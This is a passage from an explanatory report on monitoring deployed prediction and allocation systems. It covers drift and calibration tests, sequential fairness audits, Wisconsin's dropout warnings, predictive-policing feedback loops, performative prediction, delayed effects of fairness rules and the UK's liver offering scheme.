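*F*₀(*x*) is the share of baseline cases with a value of *x* or less, and *F*₁(*x*) is the same share now. *D* is the largest difference between these two shares at any *x*. At the 5% level, *D* is significant if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁), where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of baseline and current cases. For 500 cases in each period, this limit is 0.086. If 40% of last year's applicants were under 75 and only 30% of this year's are, *D* is at least 0.10 and the test detects a change. With 100,000 cases in each period, the limit is 0.006, so even a trivial change would count as significant. The plan above therefore also requires the change to be of a minimum size.

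*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) applied this test to a hospital model. Patients' blood levels of lactate and albumin differed significantly from the training data in 2021, during the pandemic, but not in 2023.

Input tests need no outcomes, so they can run immediately. But Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, warns that such indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters clinically. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, show that a test can detect some changes but not others. They simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their test compared the distribution of a classifier's outputs over a rolling 14-day window. It detected changes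 in how often one hospital performed two kinds of blood test, and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test to a more sensitive version. It also detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave.

For the link between inputs and outcomes, a monitor can compare what the model predicted with what happened:

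*z* = Σ(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ÷ √Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of an event for case *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The top line is the number of events minus the number predicted, and the bottom line is the typical size of that difference if it were due to chance alone. A *z* beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Noori and colleagues report data from Mount Sinai, a New York health system that uses a model to predict which patients will miss appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but 58.5% were. Over 2,122 records, that is about 1,241 missed appointments against 673 predicted, which makes *z* at least 26. Some records may concern the same patient, which would weaken the evidence, but chance is not a plausible explanation.

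This case also shows a weakness of the test, which is that *z* can rise when the mix of patients changes, even if no group changes its behaviour. If a model is right for every kind of patient, such a change moves predictions and outcomes together, and *z* stays near zero. The New York model was not right for every kind of patient. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the records, and 42.2% of them were for women's health, compared with 5.9% at other times. If the hospital had moved many more appointments to the evening, *z* would have risen. A monitor should therefore calculate *z* within groups as well as overall.

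For decisions, a monitor can compare the share of people selected in two periods:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) ÷ √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁))

The two shares are *s*₀ and *s*₁, and *s* is the share in both periods combined. If the care agency served 150 of 500 applicants last year and 115 of 500 this year, *z* is −2.5, a significant fall. The formula assumes that decisions are independent of each other, which is only roughly true when applicants compete for one budget.

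When the share served falls, either the applicants or the system may have changed. To find out which, the agency can run last year's complete rounds through this year's software and count the decisions that differ. With a points table or an ordinary optimisation model, the count should be zero unless someone changed the code, the weights or the limits. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the baseline for a rerun would have to allow for that variation. At a San Diego hospital system, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions for reports on the quality of sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but 86.4% of the time when the question was whether the patient had an infection.

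Drift can also be a good sign. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that a useful model ought to change the world it operates in. For example, if a home care programme keeps people out of hospital, next year's applicants will look different because the programme worked.

### When outcomes arrive late

Reviewers must wait to check other forecasts as well as the lung score's five-year ones. Rao and colleagues report that true outcomes are often late, expensive to obtain or missing.

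One remedy is to judge each group of cases only when its outcomes are complete. This is accurate, but the system may do harm in the meantime. Tracking an earlier measure, such as survival at one year, is quicker, but that measure is a proxy, and the Obermeyer study showed how a plausible proxy can mislead.

A third remedy works when staff can establish the truth now, at a cost. They check a small random sample, and a cheaper method, such as another model, judges all the cases. Zhang and colleagues then correct the cheap judgements using the sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

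error rate = cheap estimate for unchecked cases + (true rate in sample − cheap estimate for sample)

Suppose a language model reads 1,000 care assessments and judges 12% of them wrong. Caseworkers visit another 50 applicants and find that 20% of the assessments were wrong. The language model had judged 14% of those 50 wrong, which is 6 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%.

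On average, this gives the right answer however poor the cheap judge is. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise, and Zhang and colleagues adjust how much weight the judge gets. The operator still has to pay for some checks in every period. The researchers tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its value for allocation decisions is still unproven. It also can't help when the outcome lies in the future, because a caseworker can't check today whether someone will be alive in five years.

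### When outcomes exist only for the people selected

The care agency never observes what A would have gained, so it cannot tell from its records that it has underestimated people like A, and a model retrained on those records will repeat the mistake. A lender has the same problem with people it turns down.

The remedy is to check a small random sample of cases. For systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. This would take radiologists' time but would not disadvantage any patient.

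Random selection does more harm when it decides who gets help. Suppose the agency holds a round every week with three applicants like A, B and C. In one round in ten, it tosses a coin between the two plans that use its hours best, A alone or B and C together. People like A then receive care in 5% of rounds. The benefit in those rounds is 9 instead of 13, which lowers the average only from 13 to 12.8, but each time two people go without care they would have received under the model's plan. The agency learns the outcome for someone like A about 2.6 times a year, so useful evidence would take years to accumulate. Randomising more rounds would provide it sooner but lower the average benefit further.

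The agency must also record the probability of each selection. Only one in 20 As received care, so the agency has to count each of them 20 times when it estimates how everyone would fare. A few heavily weighted cases can then change the estimate substantially. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) puts an upper limit on the average time needed to detect a difference between groups from such data. Halving the smallest selection probability roughly quadruples that limit.

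Some operators will reject random selection on ethical grounds, particularly when allocating organs. A milder version randomises only among people whose scores are nearly tied. This sacrifices less benefit but provides no evidence about people who score far below the cutoff.

### Why repeated testing misleads

False alarms build up over months as they do across many groups. If an operator tests at the 5% level once a month for three years, on new data each time, and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

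1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

On average there will be 1.8 false alarms. Staff who investigate one may take the next alarm less seriously, even if it is real.

If the operator adds each month's data to the old data and tests the total, successive results resemble each other, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But an operator who tests for long enough will still almost certainly get one, as will an auditor who keeps collecting cases until the result is significant.

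The operator could divide the 5% among the 36 tests, testing at about the 0.14% level each month. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. But each monthly test then needs about twice as many cases to have the same chance of detecting a real difference. The plan also ends after month 36, when the 5% has been used up.

### Betting against a fair system

Chugg and colleagues solve this by treating an audit as a series of bets. Their method belongs to sequential testing, in which the analyst may look at the results after every case. They imagine a sceptic who suspects that a system treats two groups differently and starts with 1 unit of money. In each step the sceptic sees one decision from each group, written *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, where 1 means selected and 0 means not selected. The wealth *K* changes as follows:

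*Kₜ* = *Kₜ*₋₁ × (1 + *λₜ*(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁))

The stake, *λ*, is the share of the money at risk. The sceptic may change it at every step but must choose it before seeing the next pair. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours the first group, and a negative stake is a bet that it favours the second.

With a stake of 0.4, wealth goes from 1 to 1.4 if the system selects only the person from the first group. If it then selects both people or neither, wealth stays at 1.4. If it next selects only the person from the second group, wealth falls to 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

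If the system is fair, the sceptic's gains and losses balance on average, whatever the stake. If it is unfair, a well-chosen stake makes the sceptic's wealth grow. The auditor declares the system unfair when that wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which implies that if the system is fair, the chance that the sceptic's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the sceptic stops on reaching 20. If that happened in more than 5% of audits of fair systems, average wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting wealth, and the sceptic would be making money on average from a fair game. The test is useful for monitoring because the auditor can look every day, stop early or continue for ten years, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is still at most 5%.

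Detection takes longer when the gap is smaller. If a system selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other, wealth reaches 20 after about 73 pairs on average with the best stake for this case, 0.4. For rates of 20% and 16%, it takes about 1,100 pairs on average, and about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detection. A single test planned in advance needed about 1,440 cases per group for the same chance. Being free to look at any time therefore requires more data, and the difference is larger in practice because the auditor has to learn a good stake from the data as they arrive.

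It is fairer to compare betting with tests that operators repeat. Chugg and colleagues did this using data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. When they repeated a standard test without correction, it raised false alarms far more often than intended. With a correction, the standard test was usually slower than betting.

They also provide a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. Without it, a system with a harmless half-point gap would trigger an alarm given enough cases.

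Timans and colleagues use the same approach to monitor errors. If *z* is the size of the error in a case, from 0 to 1, and *ε* is the highest acceptable average error, the test multiplies wealth by 1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*) after each case. The alarm again sounds when wealth reaches one divided by the accepted chance of a false alarm. The method makes no assumption about how conditions change, but it needs the outcome of each case, so late outcomes delay the alarm. The guarantee covers one test at a time, so an operator that watches ten measures and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across all ten can raise the threshold for each from 20 to 200.

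An operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. The rule of Zhang and colleagues is also valid at any time, but it uses the average error since launch, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose a system's error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 20%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. Even with perfect measurement, the average would take two more years to reach the 15% limit. Restarting the calculation at intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

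### What monitoring found in a Swiss intensive care unit

Noori and colleagues used MedLog to follow BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. Over 114 days they collected 223,840 records on 212 patients.

Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated and for those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour. Doctors are already at the bedside then and the model has little data, so retraining might not have helped.

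The log also showed that risk scores were lower when laboratory results were old, a danger that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken a falling score as a sign of improvement when it only reflected old data. The developers had looked for this kind of problem before launch and found a minor effect, but they had excluded the cases with missing measurements, where it was worst.

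The model may also have influenced its own inputs. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, patients had a lactate test 74% of the time, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. Noori and colleagues could not tell whether doctors ordered tests because of the alarms or because they had noticed the same deterioration themselves. If the alarms prompted the tests, this was a feedback loop, because new measurements affect the model's next score.

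BEACON was less accurate for women, with an AUROC of 0.81 for circulatory failure against 0.87 for men. The team tracked this gap in 18-day periods with a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations over time so that small but persistent changes become visible. In early February 2026, the total reached 0.231, just above the warning line of 0.225, and then fell. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably came from small numbers of patients in some periods. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain the overall gap between women and men, which was there throughout the study. A CUSUM chart is a poor tool for judging a gap that has existed from the start, because it is designed to detect changes.

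The study did not measure whether monitoring improved patients' health. Many hospitals do much less. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Cost is one obstacle. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, who helped create its monitoring framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

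## How can long-term effects on society be measured?

Monitoring can show that people's outcomes changed while a system was in use, but not that the system caused the change. The system's effect is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened to them without it, or under a different rule. What would have happened is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. If the care agency gives B five hours of help and B stays out of hospital, no record will show whether B would have stayed out anyway.

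Researchers therefore have to estimate the counterfactual from other people, other places or a model. Four designs are common.

| Design | What stands in for the counterfactual | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollout | Places that a lottery left without the system for now | The system in one place does not affect people in another | There are too few places, or all of them get the system before its effects appear |
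| Cut-off comparison | People who just missed a threshold | Only the decision changes abruptly at the threshold | Staff adjust scores to get people over the line |
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | The change over the same period in places without the system | Both places would otherwise have changed by the same amount | Places adopt the system because things there were already changing |
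| Simulation | A model of how people and institutions behave | The model is right about the behaviour that matters | People respond in ways the builders left out |

A lottery gives the most convincing comparison, because the two groups then differ, on average, only in whether the system is used. With an optimisation model, the lottery should usually pick places rather than people. Suppose the care agency used the model for half its applicants and its old rules for the rest, with everyone drawing on the same ten hours. Any extra hour given to the model's half would be taken from the other half, so the comparison would count it twice. Picking whole agencies avoids this but takes many more cases, because people who use the same agency tend to have similar outcomes. The usual multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per agency and *ρ* is the share of the variation in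 outcomes that lies between agencies. With 100 people per agency and a *ρ* of 5%, the multiplier is about 6. Telling 20% from 16% would then take about 8,600 cases (86 agencies) per group instead of 1,440 cases.

A lottery also cannot measure effects that take ten years of use to build up, because new applicants have no control group once the remaining agencies adopt the system.

A cut-off comparison works well for points tables and does not require a lottery. Someone who scores 49 differs little from someone who scores 50, so if outcomes jump at 50, the decision is the likely cause. The result holds only for people near the threshold. An optimisation model may not have a threshold, because who gets help can depend on how the applicants' hours fit together.

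For a before-and-after comparison, suppose that hospital admissions among the agency's applicants fall from 30% to 26% in the year after it adopts the model. At a neighbouring agency without the model, they fall from 28% to 25%. The estimated effect is (26 − 30) − (25 − 28) = −1 percentage point, not −4. This estimate is right only if admissions at the first agency would have fallen by 3 points without the model. Researchers can check whether admissions at the two agencies moved together in earlier years, but that would not rule out another cause that began at the same time, such as a team of nurses the first agency hired in the month it adopted the model.

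Simulation can cover rules nobody has tried and future periods, but it is easy to get wrong, as the blood-type error in the lung simulation showed.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. It used more than 40 facts about each student and school to estimate the chance that a student in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. Staff could look up the results online and decide whom to help.

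Such systems were spreading across the United States with little evidence that they worked. In 2014 a federal trial of 73 schools, with about 38,000 students, randomly assigned about half the schools to adopt a warning system. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that after one year the systems had slightly reduced chronic absence but had not changed suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports a reduction in course failure in the same trial. One year was too short to show whether more students graduated.

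In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues had graduation records for about 215,000 students who had received a DEWS score in 8th grade, in four cohorts starting in 2013–14. The predictions sorted students well. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUROC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that an early paper on the system had estimated.

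The scores were too low, especially for White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.60. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that DEWS served non-White students better, since their scores were closer to their actual graduation rate.

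To estimate the effect on graduation, the team used the rule that turned scores into labels. The software added about 0.03 to each score and also subtracted it, giving an upper and a lower figure. If the upper figure was below 0.785, the student's label was high risk. If the lower figure was above 0.785, it was low risk, and everyone else was moderate risk. Students just either side of a line were almost identical, so the team fitted this equation to those within 0.01 of it:

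*Y* = *α* + *τD* + *βD*(*u* − 0.785) + *γ*(*u* − 0.785)

*Y* is 1 if the student graduated on time, *u* is the upper figure, and *D* is 1 if *u* is below 0.785. The terms with *β* and *γ* let the chance of graduating change gradually with the score. The jump at the line, *τ*, is the effect of being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk. For the line between low and moderate risk, the lower figure replaces *u*.

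| Change in label | Students near the line | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. Given the width of that interval, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 10 points or more. Detecting 4.8 points as reliably would take about four times as many students near the line, or about 16 year groups instead of four.

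The estimate also covers only borderline students in districts that logged on at least once a year. It is of little use for judging the effect on a student with a score of 0.3, or how many people would have graduated if DEWS had never existed. The team therefore tried another test, using a method from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). If a prediction helps to forecast graduation even after accounting for every fact that went into it, the prediction itself may have changed the outcome. This test was also inconclusive.

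A high-risk label can harm students as well as help them. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student objected that listing children as high risk was "already labeling them". If labels discourage students or lower their teachers' expectations, the 4.8 points include that harm, because they measure the label's net effect.

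It is unclear what schools did with the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that DEWS ran until 2023, and that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help that followed. Without such data, an evaluator can't distinguish a useless warning from a useful one that schools lacked the means to act on.

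Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then selected the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so the team argues that a programme that raised graduation rates by 5 percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in one group as in the other.

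That argument holds only if the programme works about equally well for both groups, and there is little evidence that it does. Of every 100 students the full model selected, 39 did not graduate on time, compared with 32 for the school-level model. This difference matters if help works best for those at greatest risk. Targeting schools also misses struggling students in successful schools. But it is cheaper and allows remedies such as smaller classes, which individual scores cannot deliver. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers caution against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

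### When a system collects its own evidence

Wisconsin recorded whether students graduated, whatever label DEWS gave them. Many operators have no record of outcomes that is independent of their system's output, so the system can create the evidence that seems to justify it.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have 6 past records from the first and 4 from the second. Each day a patrol goes to the district with more records, where it finds 0.1 incidents on average.

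| Day | Expected records, first district | Records, second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 106 | 4 | 96% |

Suppose a predictive system sends police patrols to only one of two districts where crime is equally common. The patrols record incidents only in the district they visit, so checking the system's predictions against those records would reveal no error.

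*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule, under which the patrol chooses a district at random in proportion to past records. It models this as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. The police draw a ball to choose the district, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find crime. If crime rates are equal and the urn starts with 6 balls for the first district and 4 for the second, the first district's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. The share averages 60%, but has only about a one in five chance of settling between 45% and 55%. More data do not help, because the effects of chance in the early draws are permanent.

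Small real differences in crime between districts make the problem worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them there.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, California, where estimated drug-crime rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. When the data contained only what patrols found, all patrols eventually went to the first area. When residents' reports have equal weight, the paper's formula sends about 60% there, which is closer to the justified share but still too high.

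Their correction is to discount each incident by how often patrols go to the place where they found it. If patrols visit the first district 60% of the time and the second 40%, the police discard 60% of the incidents that patrols find in the first and 40% of those in the second. New records then accumulate at the same rate in both:

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024 a day

Over time, the shares move towards 50%. Weighting each incident by one divided by the chance of a visit works on the same principle as the care agency's randomly selected cases. The researchers also filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In simulations, its predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio.

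The correction doesn't work for the rule in the table above, which always sends the patrol to the leading district. The patrol never visits the other district, so there is no data from there to weight. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed by area and type of offence, in which case their solution may not work.

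### Predictions that change the outcome

In the policing example, the amount of crime stayed the same and only the records changed. A prediction can also change the outcome it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative". A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

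One of the paper's examples, about a biased coin, can be adapted to loans using invented numbers. Suppose that if a lender predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of another would repay. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, actual repayment moves 2 points in the same direction. The lender sees the 70% and 30% rates and predicts them next time, so repayment moves to 74% and 26%. The lender retrains its model on the new rates, and repayment moves to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, repayment settles at 75% and 25%, where the predictions match it exactly.

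Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It would pass the earlier test that compares predictions with outcomes, even though it has reduced repayment in the weaker group from 30% to 25%.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible prediction error once people have responded to it. In this example, it predicts repayment rates of about 83% and 17% for the two groups, and the actual rates become about 77% and 23%. The predictions no longer match the outcomes, but the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because people have become more predictable. "Optimal" refers only to the lender's prediction error, and the weaker group is again worse off.

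Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the error measure has a suitable mathematical shape and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise it can fail to converge.

Some predictions are meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. If prevention succeeds, the prediction looks wrong. A reviewer therefore can't tell from rising or falling accuracy whether people are better off.

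### Can a fairness rule harm the group it protects?

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. In the paper's simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only when *p* is above 80%. Without a fairness rule, it therefore makes only loans that raise scores on average.

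Suppose that, out of 100 applicants in the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the 20, whose scores rise by 52.5 points on average, so the group's average rises by 10.5. If a rule then requires equal lending rates for both groups, and the bank lends to 60% of each, it makes 40 more loans in this group. Each of these lowers the borrower's expected score by 37.5 points, so the group's average falls by 4.5 points instead of rising by 10.5.

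Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone and their average score did not fall. A rule that equalised lending rates only among people who would repay caused no decline in either case.

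The scores and default rates were real, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points. They also assumed that a refusal does not affect the applicant's score, and they followed borrowers through only one round of lending. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, the rule is less likely to do harm, because some of the extra loans go to people who can afford them. Fairness on the day of the decision does not guarantee a benefit later, but the result gives no reason to expect harm in every case.

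Later studies have found benefits as well as harms. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapted the same lending model and compared policies that minimise

(1 − *λ*) × lender's loss + *λ* × unfairness,

where *λ* is the weight on fairness. Before launch, a higher weight always means some sacrifice by the lender. Once borrowers have responded, a higher weight can be better for both sides. If fairness means minimising the burden on the worse-off group, this happens when lending to borderline applicants in the disadvantaged group leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. If fairness means equalising the burdens, the policy may also refuse more people in the advantaged group, so the lender's gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other.

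In credit-score data, low fairness weights were a poor choice for both the lender and applicants when the lender counted only the results of loans it had made. When it also counted mistaken refusals, its losses could fall because applicants had become less able to repay, since applicants who clearly can't repay are easy to refuse correctly. As with the performatively optimal model, the operator's figures can improve while people's situation gets worse.

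Other work suggests that selection rules alone may achieve little. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of lending. A fairness rule narrowed the gap in approvals, but the weaker group's scores barely improved with or without it. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) identifies conditions under which no threshold leads to long-run equality, and finds that changing people's starting position is often more effective. Rules can also affect the operator's incentives. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a model in which requiring equal impact leaves everyone worse off because firms invest less in accuracy.

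These are all models, and evidence from real policies can contradict them. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) cites Holzer's 2007 study of affirmative action in hiring, which highlighted long-term benefits for minority and low-income communities. That result may not apply to lending, because a loan that goes badly, unlike a job, leaves a person in debt. A regulator considering a fairness rule therefore needs evidence of how selection and refusal affect people in the setting where the rule would apply.

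### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

All of these estimates depend on which outcome someone chooses to measure. In the Wisconsin data, success means graduating on time, whether or not the student then finds work, so a student who graduates a year late counts as a failure. A transplant service can count deaths on the waiting list or years of life gained, and the choice may change which patients it favours.

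NIST's report on monitoring leaves out broad societal indicators, and in its section on large-scale impacts, Rao and colleagues mainly list unsolved problems. Workshop participants asked how to define impact and how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. The report cites research that found little is known about how organisations can build measures of well-being into their work. It also cites a warning from work on Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing chatbot use, that chat data do not directly reveal the full effects on society. Effects are even harder to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because there may be no central organisation to monitor their use.

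Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to find. An operator that chooses which outcomes to measure is especially prone to it. The care agency has records of hours, so it will tend to report them. To measure effects on applicants' health and their relatives' earnings, the agency would need legal permission to link its records to those of the health service and the tax authority, and preferably an outside evaluator.

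Whether a system appears harmful or beneficial can depend on how long its effects are measured. Suppose a new care rule causes two extra hospital admissions per 100 people in its first year and prevents one in each of the next five. An evaluation after one year would call it harmful, but after six years it has prevented a net three admissions per 100 people. Liu and colleagues defend a short horizon because designers usually know when a system is due for review, and because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule. A short horizon makes effects easier to attribute, but it favours systems whose benefits appear before their harms.

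The weights given to different groups can matter just as much. If a policy raises an outcome by 2 points for 90% of people and lowers it by 10 points for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8 points. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group would reject the policy if that group is the 10%. Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, a model that left out group membership ranked first whether profit counted for 30% or 90% of the total. A reviewer can easily repeat a ranking with different weights to see whether a dispute over them affects the decision.

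Statistics can't determine which outcome, time horizon or weights are right, and the operator has an interest in how all three are chosen. For a public system, an elected body or a regulator could choose them after hearing from the people affected, and publish them before launch so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Evaluators should also publish separate results for each group and at several dates, so that people who would have chosen different weights can recalculate the overall result.

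## What has monitoring of the UK's liver allocation found since 2018?

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, ranks most adults waiting for a liver by how much life a transplant should add over the next five years, so the choice of time horizon affects who gets one. This ranking, the National Liver Offering Scheme, began on 20 March 2018. Before that, the organisation offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a patient according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). The change was meant to gain more years of life from each donated liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*).

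The scheme mainly covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. These made up 4,924 of the 6,623 transplants in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose who receives it. A patient who ranks low nationally could still receive one of these livers.

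### How the score works

According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS considered three goals. It could have put the sickest patients first (need) or those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility). It chose benefit, the difference between a patient's expected survival with a transplant and without one. Before launch, Allen and colleagues simulated all three rules on patients whose records had not been used to build the models. They compared the rules on deaths and years of life, and selected benefit.

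The Transplant Benefit Score can be written as:

*TBS* = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

*S*₁(*t*) is the patient's chance of being alive *t* years after receiving this liver. *S*₀(*t*) is the chance of being alive at the same point without a transplant. The score is the area between the two curves over five years, so it can't exceed 1,826 days.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor in the calculation. Models of this kind usually start from a baseline survival curve, *B*(*t*), and adjust it:

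*S*(*t*) = *B*(*t*)^*r*, where *r* = exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x*s are the facts and the *β*s are their weights, which statisticians estimate from data on past patients. If a weight is positive, predicted survival gets shorter as the fact's value rises. A fact with a weight of zero has no effect on the prediction.

Two invented patients show why the five-year limit matters. To keep the sums simple, suppose everyone knows exactly how long each would live.

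| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain within 5 years | Gain within 10 years | Gain within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Aged 30 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Over five years, the older patient gains twice as much as the younger one and so gets the liver. The rule ignores any years the younger patient lives after the fifth. The younger patient would rank first only if the rule counted more than 14 years.

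That may be fair, because the 30-year-old can wait three years and the 65-year-old can't. If a second liver arrives in time, both live. But the younger patient will get that liver only if their score rises fast enough.

### Who watches the scheme

A committee of liver doctors monitors the scheme with support from NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians. The committee is part of the Liver Advisory Group. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* sets out the group's rules. Each of the seven transplant centres sends two clinicians and has one vote, and a representative for children has the eighth. A majority vote binds the group, but the group can only advise. According to the British Liver Trust, the final decision in the recent review of the scheme lay with NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers.

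The operator is monitoring itself with help from its users. The doctors know the patients well, but they also represent centres that compete for the same livers. The terms gave patients no vote. Late in 2025 the organisation's *Medical Director Bulletin* reported that every organ advisory group now had patient partners, and that meetings could not reach a quorum without them (Manas, 2025).

The statisticians publish long reports at intervals, which include checks that the software works as intended. For example, it should send about 10% of the livers that reach the main adult list, chosen at random, to people with less common conditions. It sent 491 out of 4,910.

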